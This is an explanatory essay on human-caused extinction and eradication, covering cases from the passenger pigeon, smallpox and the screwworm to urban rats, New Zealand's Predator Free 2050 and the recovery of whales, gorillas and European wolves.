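To illustrate the effect of predators with invented numbers, suppose each pair hatches one chick a year, half the chicks must survive to keep the colony going, and local hawks and foxes eat 10,000 chicks however many there are. A colony of a million pairs loses 1% of its chicks. A colony of 20,000 pairs loses half and barely replaces itself, and any smaller colony shrinks even without hunting. People could therefore have doomed the species while many thousands of birds were still alive. But nobody counted chicks in the last colonies,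 and hunters kept raiding the nesting grounds, so it isn't clear how much predators contributed to the extinction.

Few people expected a bird as common as the passenger pigeon to disappear. In 1857 an Ohio Senate committee considered a bill to protect the pigeon and decided that the bird needed no protection. Even after a species had died out, naturalists could be slow to blame people. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* quotes James Orton, who, despite clear evidence of overhunting, wondered whether geological upheaval, other animals or a change of climate had killed off the great auk.

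Better foresight would probably have helped the passenger pigeon, since hunters had no particular reason to want the last one. But foresight can harm a species whose price rises as it becomes rare, because collectors who hear that it is nearly gone also learn that their chance to get one is running out.

### Two viruses that people wiped out

Humans' clearest successes in deliberately eliminating species have been against two viruses, which biologists classify into species even though many don't consider them alive. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign against it in 1967, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

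The smallpox virus was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to spot, and survivors and vaccinated people were immune for years. Freeze-dried vaccine also stayed usable while being transported through hot countries. If each patient would otherwise infect five people, the disease dies out once more than four in five people are immune. Health workers could stop the spread without vaccinating four-fifths of the world, by finding each patient and vaccinating the people nearby. The United States and Russia still keep the virus in two laboratories, so it is closer to Extinct in the Wild than to Extinct.

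Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, buffalo and wildebeest, was harder to remove. An African vaccination campaign cleared it from most affected countries in the 1960s and 1970s. Governments then relaxed their efforts, and the virus spread again from the few places where it had survived. A later campaign used a vaccine that lasted for weeks without refrigeration and trained herders to give it in areas that government vets couldn't reach. The virus still infected wild animals, but it couldn't persist in them once the cattle were immune. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

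### China's campaign against sparrows

Because sparrows ate grain, the Chinese government named them in 1958 as one of four pests, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Crowds banged pots and drums to keep the birds in the air until they fell from exhaustion. Others tore down nests and smashed eggs. The campaign probably killed hundreds of millions of sparrows.

But tree sparrows also eat insects and feed them to their young, as Chinese ornithologists had pointed out. With fewer sparrows, insects did more damage to crops during the famine of 1959–1961, although the famine's main causes were farm policy and the seizure of grain. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests.

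The sparrows recovered because people stopped killing them, and because the species breeds several times a year and lives across most of Europe and Asia. A campaign that depends on millions of people leaving their work is hard to keep up. The government could organise a slaughter but had misjudged what the birds did for farmers, and the resulting harm helped to end the campaign.

### The return of the screwworm

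The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. People removed it from North and Central America by breeding flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them from planes. A female normally mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male has no offspring.

This method becomes more effective as the flies become rarer, whereas hunting usually becomes harder. Suppose an area has *F* wild females, as many wild males, and *S* sterile males, and each female that mates with a fertile male leaves five surviving daughters. The number of females in the next generation is then

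5F × F/(F + S)

If people release nine million sterile males in each generation, a population of one million wild females falls to 500,000 in the next generation, then to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and effectively zero. Real releases are less efficient, because radiation weakens the sterile males and more flies can arrive from outside.

The United States eradicated the fly in 1966, and the campaign later pushed it south as far as Panama, where officials kept releasing sterile males as a barrier. The fly remained across most of South America, where clearing it this way would probably cost too much, according to *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025). People therefore had to maintain the barrier indefinitely to keep the fly out of the north.

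Screwworm cases surged in Panama in 2023. Tri-State Livestock News' *New world screwworm confirmed in Mexico* reported that a checkpoint inspection in southern Mexico found an infested cow in November 2024. Between then and June 2026, Central America and Mexico confirmed more than 27,000 animal cases, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Bugs, Beef, and Blame*. The fly then reached a calf in Texas. The US agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said there was no reason to think it would become established if people followed the rules on treatment and animal movements, according to CNN's *Flesh-eating New World screwworm detected in Texas calf, USDA says*.

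KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports that officials had confirmed 191 screwworm infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 29 November. Of these, 104 came in November, up from 36 in October, and 97 were still active. Officials are releasing sterile flies again.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased animal movement, illegal livestock trading, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance. In the United States, Republicans blame weak border security, while Democrats blame cuts to a monitoring programme in Central America. Homeland Security News Wire says it is unclear whether the cuts contributed. The cuts came in early 2025, after the fly had reached Mexico, so they can't explain how it first broke through the barrier.

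### Should people finish the job?

Genetic engineering could make full extinction of the screwworm possible. Researchers have bred a strain whose females die unless their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline. Breeders can remove the antibiotic before a release and raise only males. This saves money, and because males need less radiation than females, they stay healthier and compete better for mates. Breeders could go further by skipping the radiation and letting the males pass the lethal gene to their daughters.

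A gene drive would go further. An ordinary gene passes from one parent to about half the offspring, but a drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If mating is random, and the drive works perfectly and does its carriers no harm, the share of gene copies without it after *n* generations is

(1 − q)^(2^n)

Here *q* is the share of insects with the drive at the start. If *q* is 1%, the share without it falls to 28% after seven generations and 8% after eight. If the drive also prevents one sex from developing or breeding, the population may collapse. Resistance can prevent the collapse, because any insect with a mutation that blocks the drive will leave more descendants than the rest.

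*Agricultural pest control with CRISPR‐based gene drive* (2017) suggests that eradicating a species may be easier than finely adjusting it, because genes essential for survival or reproduction are easier to identify than genes with subtle effects. Researchers first reported insects with modern drives in 2015, and in 2025 Kaebnick and colleagues still described a screwworm drive as needing further research and approval. Governments can also stop the work, as Burkina Faso's did in August 2025 when it halted Target Malaria, a research project that had released modified mosquitoes without a drive there as a step towards using one.

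Kaebnick's group, which included ethicists, conservation biologists and a screwworm researcher, asked whether it could ever be right to make a species extinct on purpose. Most of them thought it could be right for the screwworm, which causes painful deaths in wild and domestic animals and sometimes in people. Its removal from North and Central America is not known to have done much ecological harm, and they took its recent spread as a sign that only complete eradication might last. However, the fly may help to limit deer numbers, and some people think every species has value in itself. The group's definition of full extinction would still allow a captive population.

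The group rejected the same conclusion for the mosquitoes that spread malaria, even though malaria kills more than half a million people a year. The mosquitoes only carry the malaria parasite, which people can attack with vaccines, bed nets and better health care, or perhaps with a gene drive that stops mosquitoes from carrying it. Eliminating the parasite would also be deliberate extinction, but the group found that easier to justify. The screwworm fly does the harm itself, so there is no separate parasite to attack instead.

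The group admits that disgust may influence these judgements. Conservation biologists often say that all species have equal value, yet they have treated endangered animals for lice and mites that live on no other host. The group's answer also leaves open who should decide. People who live with the screwworm have the most at stake, but extinction would remove it for everyone. Kaebnick and colleagues would normally give local people the main say over a release, but think that full extinction may need agreement from a wider public. The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species* adds that their argument gives little justification to officials who want to let other species die out.

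They also considered drives against house mice and rats on islands, where these animals threaten native birds. Such a drive would be more humane than poison and affect only the target species. But a rodent that escaped from the island could carry the drive to the mainland, whereas poison kills only where people put it. The group considers the risk of worldwide extinction very slight, but says that nobody who favours these drives would accept more than a negligible risk. Researchers are therefore trying to build drives that die out after a limited time or work only in one local population.

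## Why do rats, cockroaches and coyotes survive attempts to remove them?

City governments fight rats with poison and traps but almost never eliminate them, partly because people feed and shelter the animals they are trying to kill. Restaurant bins supply food every night, and sewers, cellars and heaps of old furniture give rats warm places to nest. If poison kills half the rats on a street but the rubbish stays the same, each survivor has twice as much to eat, and more of its young will live.

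### Rats in sixteen cities

Few cities count their rats, so Richardson, McCoy and colleagues (2025) used public complaints and inspection reports from 16 cities, 13 of them in the United States, over periods of 7 to 17 years in *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming, urbanization*. Reports rose significantly in 11 cities, most strongly in Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas and St Louis.

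Complaints are an imperfect measure of rat numbers, since they may rise only because reporting has become easier. The team left out cities known to have changed how they collected reports, and trapping studies in several cities have found that complaints correlate with rat numbers.

Rat reports rose most in cities that had warmed most, had little greenery and were densely populated. Five factors together explained 66% of the variation between cities, and warming accounted for about two-fifths of that. But 16 cities are too few to separate the factors well. Reports didn't rise faster in winter than in summer, which they should have done if milder winters were the cause.

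Cities favour the few species that can live on what people throw away, but warming and human activity don't help rodents in general. Wan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained population decline of rodents is linked to accelerated climate warming*, found that 54 of 115 rodent populations monitored in China since 1980 had declined.

New York used much more rat poison between 2014 and 2019, yet sightings kept rising. In late 2023 and early 2024 the city began requiring buildings in some neighbourhoods to put rubbish in containers instead of bags on the pavement, and complaints there may have fallen, according to early figures. Containers reduce the number of rats a street can feed, so rats that survive poisoning can't simply breed back to their old numbers. Even so, Richardson and colleagues think most cities will never get rid of their rats completely.

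### A cockroach that avoids sugar

The German cockroach lives in buildings all over the world and in no natural habitat. *Solving the 250-year-old mystery of the origin and global spread* (Tang, Vargo and colleagues, 2024) compared DNA from 281 of these cockroaches in 17 countries. It concluded that the species evolved from the Asian cockroach about 2,100 years ago, probably by adapting to human settlements in India or Myanmar.

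The German cockroach spread west about 1,200 years ago, probably with the trade and armies of the Islamic caliphates, and east about 390 years ago with European colonial trade. The team estimates that it reached Europe about 270 years ago, which fits the first written records from the 1760s. Faster transport later let the insects survive long journeys, and heated buildings let them live in cold countries. Vargo, Crissman and colleagues (2014) report in *Hierarchical Genetic Analysis of German Cockroach (Blattella germanica) Populations* that German cockroaches move around within buildings by themselves but travel long distances only with people.

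Only about 30 of the roughly 4,500 known cockroach species are closely associated with people, according to *Cockroaches as Vectors of Pathogens and Antimicrobial Resistance*.

Pest controllers exploited the German cockroach's taste for sugar by mixing slow-acting poison with glucose. Several populations then evolved an aversion to glucose. *Enormous expansion of the chemosensory gene repertoire in the omnivorous German cockroach* explains that in these insects, glucose activates the nerve cells that normally detect bitter substances.

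A rare trait such as bait avoidance can spread quickly. Suppose one cockroach in 1,000 avoids the bait and passes the trait to all its young, while the bait kills 90% of the others in each generation. The avoiders become ten times as common relative to the rest with each generation, so after three generations they make up about half the population.

The aversion also protects young cockroaches that never come across the bait. They normally eat adults' droppings, which can contain enough poison to kill them, but *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests with New Synergists* notes that glucose-averse young avoid the droppings. The aversion may extend to other sugars, because cockroach saliva can break them down into glucose, according to *Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach*.

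But avoiding glucose puts cockroaches at a disadvantage when the glucose isn't poisoned. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, kept 48 caged populations of mixed glucose-averse and ordinary cockroaches on various diets without poison. After a year, ordinary cockroaches were more common than expected on every diet. Pest controllers who stop using glucose for a while may therefore be able to use it again later.

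The cockroaches' aversion to sugar is inherited, so no individual had to work out that the bait was dangerous. Cockroaches can also learn, and *Olfactory Learning Supports an Adaptive Sugar-Aversion Gustatory Phenotype in the German Cockroach* links learning about smells to their avoidance of sugar.

Rats rely more on learning. They take small bites of an unfamiliar food and avoid it if they soon feel ill. This caution doesn't protect them from warfarin, a poison that stops blood from clotting, because the illness starts days after the meal. Here too, natural selection then protected some populations, which evolved resistance to the poison.

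### Why coyotes spread while wolves vanished

American ranchers, bounty hunters and government agents poisoned, trapped and shot both wolves and coyotes. By the 1960s the only grey wolves left in the United States were in Alaska, in northern Minnesota and on an island in Lake Superior. But coyotes spread in the same period. In 2018 James Hody and Roland Kays used museum specimens and other records to trace the coyote's expansion since 1900 across much of North America and into Central America. Coyotes now live in every US state except Hawaii.

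Wolves live mainly on large hoofed animals. After settlers killed most of the bison, elk and deer in many areas, wolves turned to cattle and sheep, which gave ranchers a reason to exterminate the wolves. Wolves were also easy to poison because they fed on large carcasses. Coyotes kill livestock too, but they can live on mice, rabbits, insects and fruit.

Coyotes also replace their losses faster than wolves. Usually only one pair in a wolf pack breeds, and few wolves breed before they are two. A female coyote can breed before her first birthday, and is more likely to do so when hunting has left plenty of food for the survivors. In 1975 Guy Connolly and William Longhurst used a population model to estimate that coyotes could withstand losing 70% of their population every year, and that killing 75% a year would take about 50 years to wipe them out. Wolf populations generally start to shrink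 when people kill roughly a third each year.

People had removed one of the coyote's main enemies, the wolf. Wolves often kill coyotes, and after they returned to Yellowstone National Park in 1995, the number of coyotes in the north of the park fell by about half within a few years.

Nothing suggests that coyotes survived because they were cleverer than wolves. They do adjust well to people, for example by being active mainly at night in cities. A study of coyote droppings around Chicago found mostly rodents, fruit, deer and rabbits, and very little rubbish. Coyotes there seem to benefit less from food the city provides than from the scarcity of hunters and the absence of wolves.

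### Does city life take intelligence?

Early evidence from birds suggested that intelligence helps animals live in cities. In 2011 Alexei Maklakov and colleagues compared 82 species of perching birds in and around 12 French and Swiss cities. Species that bred in city centres had larger brains for their body size than those that didn't.

Later studies covered more species and found other traits that help birds succeed in cities. A 2020 study by Ferran Sayol and colleagues covered 629 bird species in 27 cities. Some successful birds, such as crows and gulls, had large brains. Others, such as pigeons, had small brains but bred many times over their lives, so a failed nest mattered less. In 2023 Montague Neate-Clegg and colleagues compared 3,768 bird species in 137 cities. City birds tended to be smaller and less territorial, lay more eggs, live longer, and use a wider range of foods and habitats.

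In 2019, Luca Santini and colleagues identified 190 mammal species that regularly live in or visit towns and cities. Large litters were the only trait these species shared across all the groups studied. Relative brain size helped in some groups but not others.

The bird studies used different definitions of success, which may account for part of the disagreement. It is harder for a species to breed in a city centre than to be seen often by birdwatchers in a suburban park. Sayol's finding is a good explanation for much of the rest, since brains will look more important in a sample with many crows than in one with many pigeons. Large brains help some animals live in cities, but they aren't necessary, since the German cockroach depends entirely on buildings and doesn't have one.

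### Why the last rats cost the most

Whatever lets a species settle in a city, each animal costs more to catch as numbers fall, as in hunting. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 rats live in a district, and each round of trapping costs $900 and catches nine-tenths of the rats present. The first round catches 900 rats at $1 each, and the second catches 90 at $10 each.

| Round | Rats at the start | Rats caught | Cost per rat |
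|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 900 | $1 |
| Second | 100 | 90 | $10 |
| Third | 10 | 9 | $100 |

Suppose a city has 1,000 rats and each round of trapping catches 90% of those left. Each round costs the same but catches a tenth as many rats as the one before, so the cost per rat rises tenfold. One rat is still alive after the third round, and if it is a pregnant female, the colony can start again. If the city stops after the first round and the 100 survivors triple each season, there will be 900 rats after two seasons, almost as many as before the trapping.

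A fast campaign can therefore cost far less than a slow one. If the city pays for a full round of trapping every season and the survivors triple between rounds, the population falls by 70% each season and drops below one rat after six seasons, at a total cost of $5,400. With half as much trapping each season, 32% of the rats survive each round. They then triple to about 95% of the previous population, so the city needs 132 seasons and spends $59,400.

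Real campaigns are often harder than this, because the survivors are harder to catch than the average animal. Removing feral goats from Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of about 29 square kilometres, took 12 years (Bomford and O'Brien, 1995, *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*). During that time the surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the vegetation grew back, which hid the goats and gave them enough food to double their birth rate. Finding the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting.

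Even a campaign that would succeed may not look worth paying for, because people value future benefits less than immediate ones. In an example from Bomford and O'Brien, eradication costs $16 per hectare each year for ten years, and freedom from the pest is worth $8 per hectare each year. If the benefits begin once the pest is gone, then without discounting they match the costs 30 years after the campaign starts. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the costs are worth $98 per hectare today, while the benefits are worth only $31, even if they last forever.

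### What eradication requires

Bomford and O'Brien give six conditions for eradication. Eradication is possible only if the first three hold, and the other three determine whether it is better than continued control. The table shows roughly how the conditions apply in three places.

| Condition | South Georgia | Alberta | New Zealand's main islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing outpaces breeding, even when few animals are left | yes | yes, in new colonies | in some areas |
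| No animals arrive from outside | yes, with checks on ships | no | not in individual cleared areas |
| Every breeding animal is at risk | yes | yes, in new colonies | not yet in towns |
| People can detect the last few | yes | usually | with difficulty |
| Eradication is worth more than control | probably | not applicable | unproven |
| The public and the law allow it | yes | yes | partly |

South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic, met all these conditions. Rats had arrived with sealers and whalers and were eating seabird eggs and chicks. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped poisoned bait on more than 1,000 square kilometres. Glaciers that the rats couldn't cross divided the island, so teams could clear one area without rats returning from the next. The island also had no permanent residents who might have left rubbish for the rats to eat or objected to the poison.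 Searchers with trained dogs later found no rats, and in 2018 the South Georgia Heritage Trust declared the island free of them.

In 2022 Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from 998 islands, and 88% had succeeded. Conservationists choose islands where they expect to succeed, so this doesn't mean that 88% of all islands could be cleared.

An eradication campaign can fail even if it kills almost every animal. John Parkes, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, warned that a campaign that kills 99% of a population has failed if its aim was eradication. In 2011 conservationists dropped poison on Henderson Island in the South Pacific to kill its tens of thousands of rats. Genetic tests later suggested that only about 60 to 80 survived, but their descendants repopulated the island.

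Alberta, in western Canada, has kept rats out for more than 70 years even though it fails the second condition, but it has never been able to stop working at it. Brown rats reached its eastern border in 1950, and the province acted before they could settle widely. Inspectors still patrol a strip of farmland about 600 km long beside Saskatchewan and destroy any colony they find. Mountains to the west, forest to the north and cold winters make other routes difficult. The province also bans pet rats. In 2012, officials removed a colony found in a rubbish dump at Medicine Hat.

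Keeping pests out of an area can cost nearly as much each year as removing them did. Bomford and O'Brien report that killing the resident foxes at Yathong Nature Reserve in Australia cost $18,000, and keeping others out cost about $16,000 a year.

### New Zealand's attempt at a whole country

New Zealand is attempting a much larger eradication than South Georgia's, in places where people live. Its Predator Free 2050 programme, launched in 2016, aims to eradicate possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three species of rat from the whole country by 2050. The Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026) adds feral cats to the list. Mice and hedgehogs remain subjects for research.

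The department distinguishes eradication, after which predators can't return, from elimination, in which people clear an area and keep catching newcomers before they breed. The programme's mainland successes so far are eliminations. One project has removed possums from more than 100,000 hectares of South Westland, and another has cleared predators from Wellington's Miramar Peninsula, where native birds have increased by 136%. Possums are also gone from the Otago Peninsula, but the New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) includes money to stop them coming back.

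Rats are harder to remove from towns than from forests because aircraft can't drop poison on towns, and rats can breed wherever people don't cooperate. The programme's goal for 2030 is one predator-free city. Wellington is the furthest along, and is due to receive NZ$5.5 million over five years for work across 18,500 hectares where more than 200,000 people live, according to the Department of Conservation's *Wellington Te Whanganui-a-Tara to lead next phase of Predator Free 2050* (2026). Auckland will get its first elimination project in a mainland urban area, according to the New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026).

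Most of New Zealand's effort still goes into keeping pest numbers down. In 2026 South Island beech forests dropped trillions of seeds, which feed rats, which in turn feed stoats. The New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) describes the resulting control programme as the Department of Conservation's largest ever. It will cover a million hectares in 2026–27, only 12% of public conservation land. The strategy's goal is to eliminate mammalian pests from at least five million hectares of backcountry by 2040.

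Adding feral cats to the Predator Free 2050 list will test the second and sixth conditions. The Department of Conservation's *What you need to know now feral cats are on the Predator Free 2050 list* (2025) reports that over 90% of 3,398 public submissions supported targeting feral cats or managing cats in general better. However, people who send submissions may not represent the public, and many New Zealanders keep cats. SPCA New Zealand, an animal welfare charity, supports protecting native species but wants more humane ways to kill predators. It also warns that the feral population can't be removed without dealing with other cats that may add to it. Decades earlier, Bomford and O'Brien similarly judged that feral cats probably can't be eradicated where people keep cats as pets.

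The programme has cleared large areas of mainland and so far kept them clear, but it has not shown that this can be done everywhere at a price the country will pay. Under the strategy, expansion across the country would be considered after 2030, if research makes removal cheaper and reinvasion easier to stop. On present evidence, complete eradication by 2050 looks unlikely, especially for rats in towns, although possums may disappear from much of the country.

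### Tolerance, cost or incapacity?

Cost explains much of cities' apparent tolerance of rats. If each rat in the illustrative district does $20 of damage, a city will pay $10 a rat for the second round of trapping but not $100 a rat for the third. It will then leave the remaining ten rats alone until they breed and complaints start again. This calculation omits the damage their descendants will do, which is the main reason to pay for the third round when no new rats can arrive.

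Money isn't the only obstacle in cities, however. Richardson and colleagues found no link between a city's economic output per person and the trend in its rat numbers. This is weak evidence, because they studied only sixteen cities and a rich city may spend little on rats. But no city, rich or poor, has yet found a way to reach every rat while its residents keep producing rubbish. The German cockroach presents the same problem on a larger scale. People can clear a single building, but eliminating the species would mean treating infested buildings across the world before the insects could move between them.

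Coyotes benefit more from tolerance than rats and cockroaches do. The US government kills tens of thousands of coyotes a year, mostly to protect livestock, but it isn't trying to eradicate them, and many cities leave them alone unless they threaten people or pets. People might fail to eradicate them even if they tried, because they would have to kill so many each year.

A species that people can't remove may survive only until they have better tools. Rats lived on South Georgia for about 200 years, including decades when whalers worked there and had good reason to want them gone. The rats had not changed by 2011, but people now had helicopters, satellite navigation and a poison that made rats feel ill only after they had eaten a lethal dose.

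## Why do people keep or protect some species they could destroy?

People have long been able to wipe out cattle, gorillas and whales, but these animals survive, unlike South Georgia's rats. People may keep or spare an animal because it is useful, because they are fond of it, or because they think it wrong to harm it. A law can also restrain people who have none of these reasons. Restraint is easier when it means giving up little, as when nobody needs a whale's oil.

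### What usefulness protects

Cattle descend from the aurochs, a large wild ox that once lived across much of Europe, Asia and North Africa. The aurochs is now extinct, but there are about 1.5 billion cattle. In 2012 Ruth Bollongino and colleagues estimated from ancient DNA that European-type cattle come from only about 80 female aurochs, which people tamed in the Near East some 10,500 years ago. People also domesticated aurochs in India, and Svenning and colleagues note that the Indian form survives only as domestic cattle.

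Farmers took the aurochs' land, and hunters killed many of the remaining animals. Polish kings reserved the hunting of the last herd for themselves and had local villagers look after it. The herd still shrank from about 50 animals in the mid-sixteenth century to four in 1601, and the last cow died in 1627. People kept the aurochs' descendants, domestic cattle, because they were useful, but these cattle helped to push out their wild relatives. They grazed in the last herd's forest and may have brought diseases.

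Honeybees have a similar advantage over other bees. Beekeepers manage about 100 million hives worldwide, far more than in 1961. US beekeepers lost an estimated 56% of their colonies in the year to April 2025, but they can replace such losses by splitting the surviving colonies and buying new queens. To recover fully from a 56% loss, they have to turn each surviving colony into about 2.3 colonies on average.

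People keep honeybees, but not most of the other 20,000 or so species of bee. In 2021 Eduardo Zattara and Marcelo Aizen found about a quarter fewer bee species in records from 2006 to 2015 than in those from before 1990, though changes in how people collect bees could explain part of the drop. Wild bees are useful too. In a 2013 study of 41 crop systems, Lucas Garibaldi and colleagues found that extra visits by wild insects increased the number of flowers that set fruit twice as much as extra visits by honeybees. But usefulness protects an animal best when the person who pays to keep it also gets the benefit. A beekeeper can sell honey and rent out hives, while a farmer who protects wild bees shares the benefit with every neighbour.

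### More chickens, worse lives

Farmers slaughter more than 75 billion chickens a year, up from fewer than 7 billion in 1961. Few birds have ever been more numerous. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised meat chickens from breeding lines of 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks the birds weighed an average of 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kg, so most of the difference came from breeding.

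Fast growth strains the legs of meat chickens. Toby Knowles and colleagues examined 51,000 British meat chickens in 2008, at an average age of 40 days. More than 27% walked poorly, and 3.3% could hardly walk. The parents of these birds have the same appetite but must live long enough to breed, so farmers commonly keep them hungry to stop them growing too heavy.

The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen argued that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be hardly any pigs. Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, replied that an animal that never exists loses nothing. Philosophers still disagree about whether bringing an animal into existence can benefit it. Even if it can, the animal's life has to be worth living, and we can't tell from the number of chickens whether their lives meet that standard.

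### Whales after the ban

Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, agreed to halt commercial hunting from 1986. Cebu Daily News' *Whale supergroup shows rebound from hunting but Iran war endangers them* reports that humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere have recovered from fewer than 10,000 at the height of whaling to more than 100,000.

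Zerbini, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation*, reconstructed the history of the humpbacks that breed off eastern South America. Their model calculates each year's population from the last:

next year's whales = N + rN[1 − (N/K)^2.39] − whales killed

Here *N* is the current population, *K* is the population the ocean can support, and *r* is the population's maximum growth rate. In the model, the population fell from about 27,000 in 1830 to 450 in the mid-1950s. By 2019 it had recovered to 93% of its original size, with a plausible range of 73% to 100%. That recovery implies average growth of about 6.5% a year.

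The moratorium was not the only cause of these humpbacks' recovery. They began to recover about a decade before the IWC protected the species in the mid-1960s, probably because too few were left to attract many whalers. But illegal hunting continued after the IWC's protection, and Zerbini and colleagues say it reduced several whale populations to dangerously low levels before the moratorium.

Other whales have recovered less well. Whitehead and Shin (2022), in *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales*, estimate that about 845,000 sperm whales were alive in 2022, down from 1.95 million before whaling. They suggest that recovery stayed slow long after whaling stopped because whalers had killed so many males or broken up groups of females. North Pacific humpbacks doubled to about 33,500 between 2002 and 2012, then fell 20% by 2021. *Bellwethers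 of change* links the fall to a loss of prey and a severe marine heatwave.

Researchers disagree about whether new products or new laws saved the whales. *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, by Messinger and Trembath, argues that substitutes came before the laws. Coal gas and kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century. By 1971 some lubricant makers were reporting that synthetic additives worked as well as sperm whale oil, and the United States passed its Marine Mammal Protection Act the next year. The article was published by the Breakthrough Institute, which favours technological solutions to environmental problems.

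Fielding takes the opposite view in *What have whales got to do with fossil fuels and renewable energy*. Petroleum engines let whalers catch the fast species, and food manufacturers still wanted whale oil because people can't eat petroleum. The dates also support Messinger and Trembath less than the two suggest. The United States had listed sperm whales as endangered in 1970 under a law that restricted imports, so manufacturers already had a legal reason to look for substitutes.

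Whalers had also destroyed much of their own business. The world's catch peaked in the early 1960s, then fell as whales became scarce and expensive to find. By 1982 few countries had a large whaling industry to lose. Nathaniel Philbrick, who has written a history of whaling, told Freakonomics Radio that nobody seemed to regard whales as majestic while people's livelihoods depended on killing them.

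Scarcity and substitutes can't fully explain why the ban on commercial whaling remains now that some populations could support hunting again. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that a resolution that would have opened a path to commercial whaling failed at the IWC's 2026 meeting. In *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, a statement from Britain's environment department, Defra, a minister calls whales awe-inspiring and commercial whaling unnecessarily cruel, an objection that would apply however many whales there were.

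Weak demand also limits whaling where it continues. Iceland called off its hunts in 2024 and 2025 partly because they weren't profitable enough, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). The country killed 80 fin whales in 2026 and is considering a permanent ban. WAMC reports that people in Japan eat about 5,000 tons of whale meat a year, down from around 200,000 in the 1960s.

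Protecting a species is much harder when people have to give something up for it, as with the North Atlantic right whale. The species has been protected from whaling since 1935, but only about 380 remain, and ships and fishing gear keep killing them. In 2022 the US fisheries agency proposed extending its speed limits to smaller vessels. It withdrew the plan in January 2025, saying it had too little time to deal with the public comments.

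### Guards and vets for mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, numbered fewer than 620 in the 1980s, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026). Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports that counts in 2015 and 2018 put the total at 1,063, and that early results from a new census show further growth. The rise to 1,063 averaged about 2% a year. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) gives only about 300 for 1990, but that figure may cover just one of the two separate populations.

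In 2011 Martha Robbins and colleagues compared two sets of gorillas in the Virunga Mountains using records from 1967 to 2008. Both lived in well-guarded parks. One set was accustomed to people, so staff could watch each group all day and vets could treat injuries and illnesses. Those gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, while the others declined by 0.7% a year. Robbins's team estimated that veterinary care explained up to 40% of the difference and thought better protection from poachers explained most of the rest.

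Tourists who are fond of gorillas fund much of this protection, paying $800 in Uganda and $1,500 in Rwanda for a permit to visit a group. Both countries are poor, so the money comes largely from richer ones. Neighbouring communities receive a share, which gives people who may feel no affection for gorillas a reason to tolerate them. But visitors can infect gorillas with human diseases, and allAfrica's *Gorilla Tourism At Risk As Report Urges Stricter Tracking Rules* (2026) describes an assessment that found gaps in the enforcement of visitor rules.

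Gorillas elsewhere have had no such recovery. Eastern lowland gorillas, which belong to the same species as mountain gorillas, have declined by about 60% in 20 years to fewer than 7,000, which Deutschlandfunk attributes to poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict. People presumably value them almost as much, but animals scattered across a war zone are far harder to guard. National protected areas cover only 17% of the range of western chimpanzees, according to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*.

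### Why Europe has wolves again

Large mammals have recovered strongly in Europe. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s red deer and wild boar have more than quadrupled, wolves have increased at least 19-fold, and beavers and European bison more than 160-fold. The largest increases began from very low numbers. Bison had died out in the wild by 1927, and today's herds descend from 12 captive animals.

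Svenning's team attributes the recovery to greater public tolerance in rich regions. That explanation fits bison and beavers well, because people deliberately bred or reintroduced them. The recovery of deer and boar owes more to hunters, who limited their kills to keep up the supply. Eating farmers' maize also helped boar recover.

Wolves mostly came back by themselves once laws restricted hunting and their prey recovered. Farmers had also abandoned much poor land, which left more cover and fewer people. In 2021 Marta Cimatti and colleagues found that the spread of Europe's large carnivores was associated with human population density and changes in land cover. But wolves also need land where people don't shoot them. When wolves recolonised Germany, they often settled first on military training grounds. In 2019 Ilka Reinhardt and colleagues found that people killed fewer wolves there than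 in nature reserves.

Tolerance has weakened as wolves have spread. Wolves kill about 56,000 farm animals a year in the European Union, or 0.02% of all farm animals there, and governments pay about €17 million in compensation, according to a 2025 study by Cecilia Di Bernardi and colleagues. These losses are small for a rich continent but heavy for a few shepherds. In 2025 the EU downgraded the wolf from strict protection, which makes it easier for member states to allow hunting, though they must still keep wolf populations healthy.

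### Where the money goes

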